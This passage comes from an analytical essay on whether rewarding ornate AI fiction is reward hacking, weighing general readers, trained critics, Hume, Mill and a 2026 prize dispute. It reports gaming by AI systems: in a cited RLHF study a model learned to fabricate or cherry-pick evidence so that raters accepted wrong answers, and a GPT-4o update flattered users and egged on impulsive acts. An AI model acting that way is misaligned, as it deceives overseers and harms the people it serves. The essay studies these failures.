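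Meskin and colleagues think repeated viewing helped students notice Kinkade's garish colors and hackneyed imagery. Meskin compares this to drinking a badly made ale, whose faults may not be obvious at the first sip. If kitsch fiction works the same way, a survey of first impressions would overstate how much people enjoy it over time.

However, the experiment compared only two painters. Three of the researchers chose the "bad" art by their own judgment, and people might tire of some feature other than quality, such as Kinkade's glowing light. Their plans for follow-up experiments had a more serious flaw. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but dropped him when they began to like his paintings more. Leaving out supposedly bad art that improves with exposure would bias the results toward their own theory. Cutting later broadly agreed with the original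 study but had some reservations about its methods.

*Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that the effect of repeated viewing also depends on when people judge the images. In the studies it compares, ratings tend to fall when people judge continuously, and liking tends to rise when they look first and judge later. The Kinkade ratings fell even though students looked first and judged later, so the timing of the judgments can't explain every decline.

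In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, viewers with little experience of art came to like challenging portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they merely became familiar with them. Viewers with more expertise came to like the portraits more even after familiarization alone, perhaps because they analyzed them without being asked. By analogy, people who reread a difficult story might come to like it more mainly if they think about it as they read, and a quick survey would miss that change.

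Recent experiments with AI images found that repeated viewing did not reduce enjoyment. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) showed 303 people a set of AI-generated surrealist landscapes, each three times, then had them rate those images and some new ones. The average liking was 3.13 out of 5 for the repeated images and 3.11 for the new ones. Three viewings of a few seconds, all in one sitting, are a much weaker test of repeated exposure than seven weeks of classes.

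Smith's experiment with abstract paintings also suggests that researchers who ask only about liking could miss a decline in how much people are moved. One group of viewers rated how much they liked each painting, and another rated how much it moved them. The first group liked paintings they had already seen three times about as much as new ones (2.97 compared with 2.98), but the second group was less moved by the repeated paintings (2.96 compared with 3.19). People could likewise keep liking AI stories while feeling less and less when they read them.

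Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on repeated exposure to AI prose. The nearest evidence is *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), which studied about 573,000 English-language conversations that users of a free ChatGPT service had agreed to make public between April 2023 and May 2024. About 34% involved fiction, mostly because of a few heavy users. Counting only one conversation per user reduced the share to 7.1%.

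Some of those users asked for nearly the same story repeatedly, sometimes for months. One user asked in more than 30 conversations for versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user changed details each time, such as making Meredith's scarf magical or her father a killer.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have kept asking because they were dissatisfied, but think many enjoyed the endless variations. They also point out that predictability isn't necessarily a fault in fanfiction and erotica, the genres people requested most. The conversations show that repetition doesn't put everyone off, at least when readers choose the story themselves. But we can't tell how many people grew bored, because bored users could leave and users never rated the stories.

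Rereading one story also differs from reading many stories in the same style. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes four kinds of phrasing that recur far more often in AI text than in human writing: character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. Readers could enjoy these at first and tire of them later, as Ismayilzada and colleagues' experts may have after reading hundreds of stories.

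An experiment could test this by giving one group of general readers a new AI story every day for several weeks and another group a new human story. Both groups would then read new pairs of stories, one AI and one human, and choose the one they preferred without knowing which was which. If the readers of AI stories chose the AI text much less often than the other group did, the 67% preference in the kitsch study would partly reflect how new the style was to its readers.

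## How the choice of readers changes what counts as gaming

A developer who hopes to keep readers for years needs to know whether they will tire of AI fiction, but one who only wants them to enjoy the next story doesn't. The same training run could therefore count as a success for one developer and reward hacking for the other.

The developer of a fiction-writing model could reasonably choose any of four targets:

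- what general readers enjoy right away, without knowing who wrote it
- what general readers prefer once they know who wrote it, or after reading a lot in the same style
- what trained readers judge to be good writing
- what the person who asked for the text wanted

### A worked example

Suppose a writing model's prose starts out like MFA writers' and drifts toward default AI prose during training, while a model judge gives it higher and higher scores. Based on the win rates in Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of MFA writers and language models, general readers would choose the new style over the old about 57% of the time, and trained readers about 27% of the time. The training has worked if the target is general readers' choices, but it is reward hacking if the target is trained readers' choices.

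This is only an illustration. No model judge scored those passages, and readers chose the better-written one, not necessarily the one they enjoyed more.

A developer might want to please both groups. Let w be the weight on general readers' choices, from 0 to 1, with the rest on trained readers' choices:

blended win rate = w × 57% + (1 − w) × 27%

The blended win rate reaches 50% when w is about 0.76 (0.77 if calculated from the rounded percentages). Below that weight, the drift toward AI prose makes the writing worse by the blended target. With equal weights, the blended win rate is 42%.

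The threshold is high because trained readers have the stronger preference. The win rate among trained readers is about 23 points below an even split, while among general readers it is only 7 points above, so it takes roughly three general readers to offset one trained reader. The estimate is uncertain, and combining the extremes of the two groups' 95% confidence intervals gives thresholds from about 0.62 to 0.85.

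It varies even more between models:

| AI prose | General readers' win rate | Trained readers' win rate | Weight on general readers needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 60% | 43% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, default | 62% | 19% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, default | 50% | 19% | No weight is enough |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 70% | 58% | Any weight is enough |

The choice between the groups matters only when a judge rewards something that one group likes and the other dislikes, so it doesn't matter for the fine-tuned prose.

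People with MFA training are a tiny share of the public, so if every reader counted equally, general readers would have almost all the weight, and the drift toward default AI prose would count as an improvement for Claude and GPT-4o. Anyone who calls this drift reward hacking would need a reason to give each trained reader much more weight than a general reader.

### The reader's own authority

The best reason to judge prose by general readers' immediate enjoyment is that nobody else can correct it. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the 18th-century philosopher David Hume describes a popular view that "all sentiment is right." On this view, feelings can't be false because, unlike beliefs, they aren't about anything outside the mind. A reader who enjoys a story therefore can't be mistaken about enjoying it, and a critic who hates the story has had a different experience.

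Hume thinks it goes too far to call all tastes equal. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, he says, might as well claim that a molehill is as high as a mountain. But he accepts that tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, and that some differences in taste come from temperament. "Simplicity is affected by one; ornament by another," he writes, using "affected" to mean "liked." He believes no standard can settle such a difference. If he is right, general readers don't have to justify a taste for ornate prose.

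However, a developer can't train a model on enjoyment itself, only on ratings and choices. People often make these quickly, and the results can fail to reflect what the developer hoped to measure.

### Training that misleads people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such mistakes using questions with known answers. They distinguished whether an answer was correct, whether a person with limited time approved of it, and how it scored on the automatic reward used in training, which was designed to imitate human judgment.

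The researchers trained a small version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. They then hired 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes to read the model's argument, consult the passage and decide which of two answers was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

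In one version of the experiment, the reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. Training raised the freelancers' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved the model's accuracy. In another, the reward imitated people's earlier judgments of similar arguments. After that training, the freelancers accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions, without being told to mislead anyone.

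Programming students made similar mistakes. They had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests, but training the model raised the share of faulty programs they accepted by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and even partly wrong ones passed the simple tests the students tended to write.

Raters who are supposed to judge the quality of fiction could be misled in a similar way. A hurried reader might take a striking simile as a sign of skill, much as the freelancers took a well-made argument as a sign of truth. But if the target is immediate enjoyment, a writer can't cheat by making people enjoy the story more, because that is what the developer wanted. Wen and colleagues tested small models and raters under time pressure, and didn't test fiction, so their study shows that people can be gamed but not that ornate prose games them.

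OpenAI ran into a related problem with a much larger system in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o after adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and launched it.

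The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, began withdrawing it on April 28 and later called the launch "the wrong call." The company believes that several training changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse.

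The update succeeded when judged by early users' approval but failed by OpenAI's own standard for how a model should treat people. The expert testers noticed a problem that the ratings did not reveal, but they were experienced model designers, and their unease about a chatbot's manner is only indirect evidence for trusting literary experts. Sycophancy can also do serious harm, whereas an overwritten story mostly wastes a reader's time, so a developer has less reason to overrule people's ratings of fiction.

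### What readers would choose later, or knowing more

In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That is an argument for developers to keep relying on general readers' judgment, but to ask them again after they have spent more time with the writing.

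Hume gives a reason to expect their answers to change. He says that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies a first reading and obscures a work's merits and faults, so a critic should read it more than once. He also describes a kind of beauty that is "florid and superficial," pleases at first and "soon palls upon the taste." If ornate AI prose has that kind of beauty, a judge that predicts first impressions perfectly would still reward the wrong stories. But Hume's only evidence is his own observation, and experiments that showed people the same pictures repeatedly have had mixed results.

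Time also has a larger role in Hume's theory. He points out that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Scholars disagree about which standard Hume finally adopts. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints of several, including general rules, an ideal spectator and the test of time. Developers can't wait centuries for readers' judgments, but they could afford to survey readers after a month.

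Labeling text as AI-written usually lowers its ratings, and a 57% win rate leaves little room for a penalty. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran only blind comparisons, so their results don't show whether general readers would still prefer AI prose if told that AI wrote it. They add that price could matter too. They estimate that generating 100,000 words from a prompt costs about $3, while their MFA writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. A reader who knew who wrote each book might choose the human one, but switch if the AI book were much cheaper.

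The definition of "informed preference" is therefore incomplete until someone decides what to tell readers. A company that told them the price but not the author would get a different answer from one that told them both, and it could choose the version that gave the answer it wanted. Nobody has figures on either informed or lasting preference for the shift from human prose to default AI prose, so we don't know whether rewarding that shift would be reward hacking by this standard.

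### Hume, Mill and the case for trained readers

Hume puts most of his trust in a few good critics. They need good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

He explains delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, except that one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap, which shows that the two men had noticed something real that others missed.

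The MFA writers' dislike of default AI prose has passed a modest test of this kind, since clichés account for part of it. But the test shows only that the writers detected something that is really in the prose. Readers who don't notice the clichés may enjoy the prose just as much as they would without them.

The 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to explain why such a person might still be missing something. In *Utilitarianism*, he argues that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both prefer. If they disagree, the majority's decision is final. He says people who prefer the lesser pleasure "only know their own side of the question." A trained reader has probably enjoyed both easy and difficult fiction, while some general readers may know only the easy kind.

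Mill's test depends on experience, not a degree, so it gives MFA writers less authority than it first appears to. It admits anyone who has enjoyed both kinds of writing, including a bus driver who loves thrillers and experimental novels, and excludes a graduate who has never enjoyed a thriller. The test also concerns which pleasure people would rather have, whereas the MFA writers judged which passage was better written. They preferred human prose to default AI prose by a clear majority, but this falls short of Mill's "almost all." They also narrowly preferred fine-tuned AI prose to human prose, so anyone who cites their authority against default AI prose should accept that verdict too.

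Hume's examples also open his standard to the charge of elitism. He writes that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, and he believes that most people have some defect that makes them poor judges of art. A standard built on such assumptions may count the habits of one social class as good taste.

Mill is more generous, because on his account anyone could become a competent judge. He sees no natural reason why everyone born in "a civilized country" shouldn't have enough education to take an intelligent interest in poetry and art, and he says many people lose their intellectual tastes because they lack time or opportunity. But his phrase leaves out much of the world, and wider access to education doesn't help a tired nurse who wants a good story tonight. A model trained to write what that nurse might prefer after years of study could easily write something the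 nurse enjoys less now.

These arguments support using trained readers when the goal is to judge literary merit, for example in a benchmark that claims to measure it. They give a developer less reason to rely on trained readers' taste when the goal is to entertain everyone else. In either case, the developer has to find good critics. Hume asks, "But where are such critics to be found?" and how can anyone tell them from pretenders? He answers that these are questions of fact, which people have to argue out with the best evidence they have.

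### The Commonwealth prize dispute

"The Serpent in the Grove," by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, was the Caribbean regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Accusations that AI wrote the story led to an unusually public argument about expert judgment. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*, Sharma Taylor, the judge for the region, called Nazir's language "sublime—precise yet richly evocative."

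Kejera reports in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) that Pangram found at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in two other writers' winning stories. Nazir insists that the work is his own, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

The magazine Granta, which had published the story on its website, didn't establish who or what wrote it. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said that its editors had no part in choosing the winners. The editors had shown the story to Claude, which replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but also pointed out passages that didn't fit that conclusion. Rausing noted that AI criticism of the winning writers might be biased, and wrote of the suspected AI use that "perhaps we never will know." Granta later ended its partnership with the prize, as ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership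 with Commonwealth short story* reported.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that staff had interviewed the regional winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. They didn't use AI detectors, because of concerns about consent and ownership and because detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. The Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories." Nazir won the overall prize on June 30 (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). The Foundation has since postponed the opening of the next competition to January 2027 while it reviews its rules (Commonwealth Foundation, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*).

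The dispute is therefore evidence that experienced readers can disagree sharply about ornate prose, not that a machine fooled expert judges. In *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, the writer Michel (2026) picked out sentences he considered senseless, including "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men," and asked how such a poorly written story could have won. Taylor had praised the same prose for its precision.

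Michel's reading wasn't blind, since he wrote during the controversy, before the Foundation had finished its review, and suspicion of AI may have made him harsher. The prize's early readers didn't know who had written the entries, and at least seven people read each winning story. But Michel's complaint is about particular sentences, and anyone can check whether they make sense without knowing who wrote them.

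A model judge that rewarded similar sentences would do well if the target were this panel's taste but badly if it were Michel's. So "trained readers' judgment" is too vague a target until the developer says which readers. Averaging the verdicts of a large, varied group would reduce any one person's influence, but it could produce a compromise that none of its members would defend.

Hume would ask which critics had judged the story from the right point of view. He says that a critic from another country must imagine belonging to the audience a work was written for. Michel found some of the story's language wrong for its setting, and a judge chosen for knowledge of Caribbean fiction may be better able to assess that. That knowledge helps less in deciding whether a bench can become a man, although readers from different literary traditions may differ in how literally they expect a metaphor to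 work.

Michel also reports that after he criticized an earlier OpenAI story for its meaningless sentences, some general readers agreed that the images made no sense but said they didn't care. These are anecdotes from people who chose to write to him, but they suggest that at least a few people enjoy ornate prose without expecting to understand it. For those readers, a judge that rewards how a sentence sounds over what it means might not be making a mistake.

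Another case suggests that using an AI detector instead of choosing critics would be risky, even though the MFA writers tended to reject passages that Pangram flagged. Pangram flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter," which won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Investigators examined the author's drafts and document timestamps, found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and upheld the award. A reward that subtracted points for a high Pangram score would have penalized a story that an expert panel had honored.

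The accuracy of detectors is a separate dispute. Kejera calls them unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. NPR cites a 2023 study that found such a bias in many detectors, but reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives for non-native writers. Even a perfect detector would only identify the author, without measuring the quality of the writing.

### What the person asking wanted

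The remaining target is what the person making the request wants. Hume says that every work of art has a purpose and that critics should judge how well it achieves it. Ornament suits a request for a lush Gothic romance but not one for a plain eulogy, even if a prize panel would admire an ornate eulogy. OpenAI made a similar point about a chatbot's personality in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

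A judge with one fixed taste is poorly suited to this target. If it always gives ornate prose an extra point, it will reward ornament in the eulogy as much as in the romance. The writer's average score could then rise while more people get writing they didn't ask for.

Chakrabarty and colleagues came close to measuring this when they asked readers about style. General readers picked default AI prose as closer to the original author's style about 51% of the time, and trained readers about 29%. The mild preference general readers had shown for the AI prose on quality almost disappeared on style. With these win rates, general readers would need a weight above about 0.97 for the AI prose's blended win rate to pass 50%. Possibly no weight would be enough, since 51% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

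If general readers' 51% really is an even split, rewarding the move to default AI prose would be reward hacking only in the broad sense, which covers cases where the target merely fails to improve. Going by trained readers' 29%, rewarding it would also be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Trained readers also agreed with one another more about style than about quality, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.41. Being able to compare a passage with the original may have helped. General readers agreed little on either question. A developer could therefore reasonably use trained readers to check whether a model has followed a request for a particular style, even if the intended audience is general readers. This check doesn't depend on trained readers having better taste.

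None of these readers had made the request, so they may have cared about different aspects of the style than a real user would. A real user may also be requesting the text for someone else. A parent who requests a bedtime story wants the child to enjoy it, and a magazine editor has to consider subscribers.

Many requests also don't specify a style. If someone asks only for a story about a lighthouse, the developer has to guess whether that person would prefer ornate or plain prose, and decide whose taste to base the guess on. The developer could avoid some of the guesswork by offering both versions and recording which one the user chooses. But that choice would mostly reflect a first impression, and a model trained on many such choices could learn to write dazzling first paragraphs that get its stories chosen, whether or not users enjoyed the rest.
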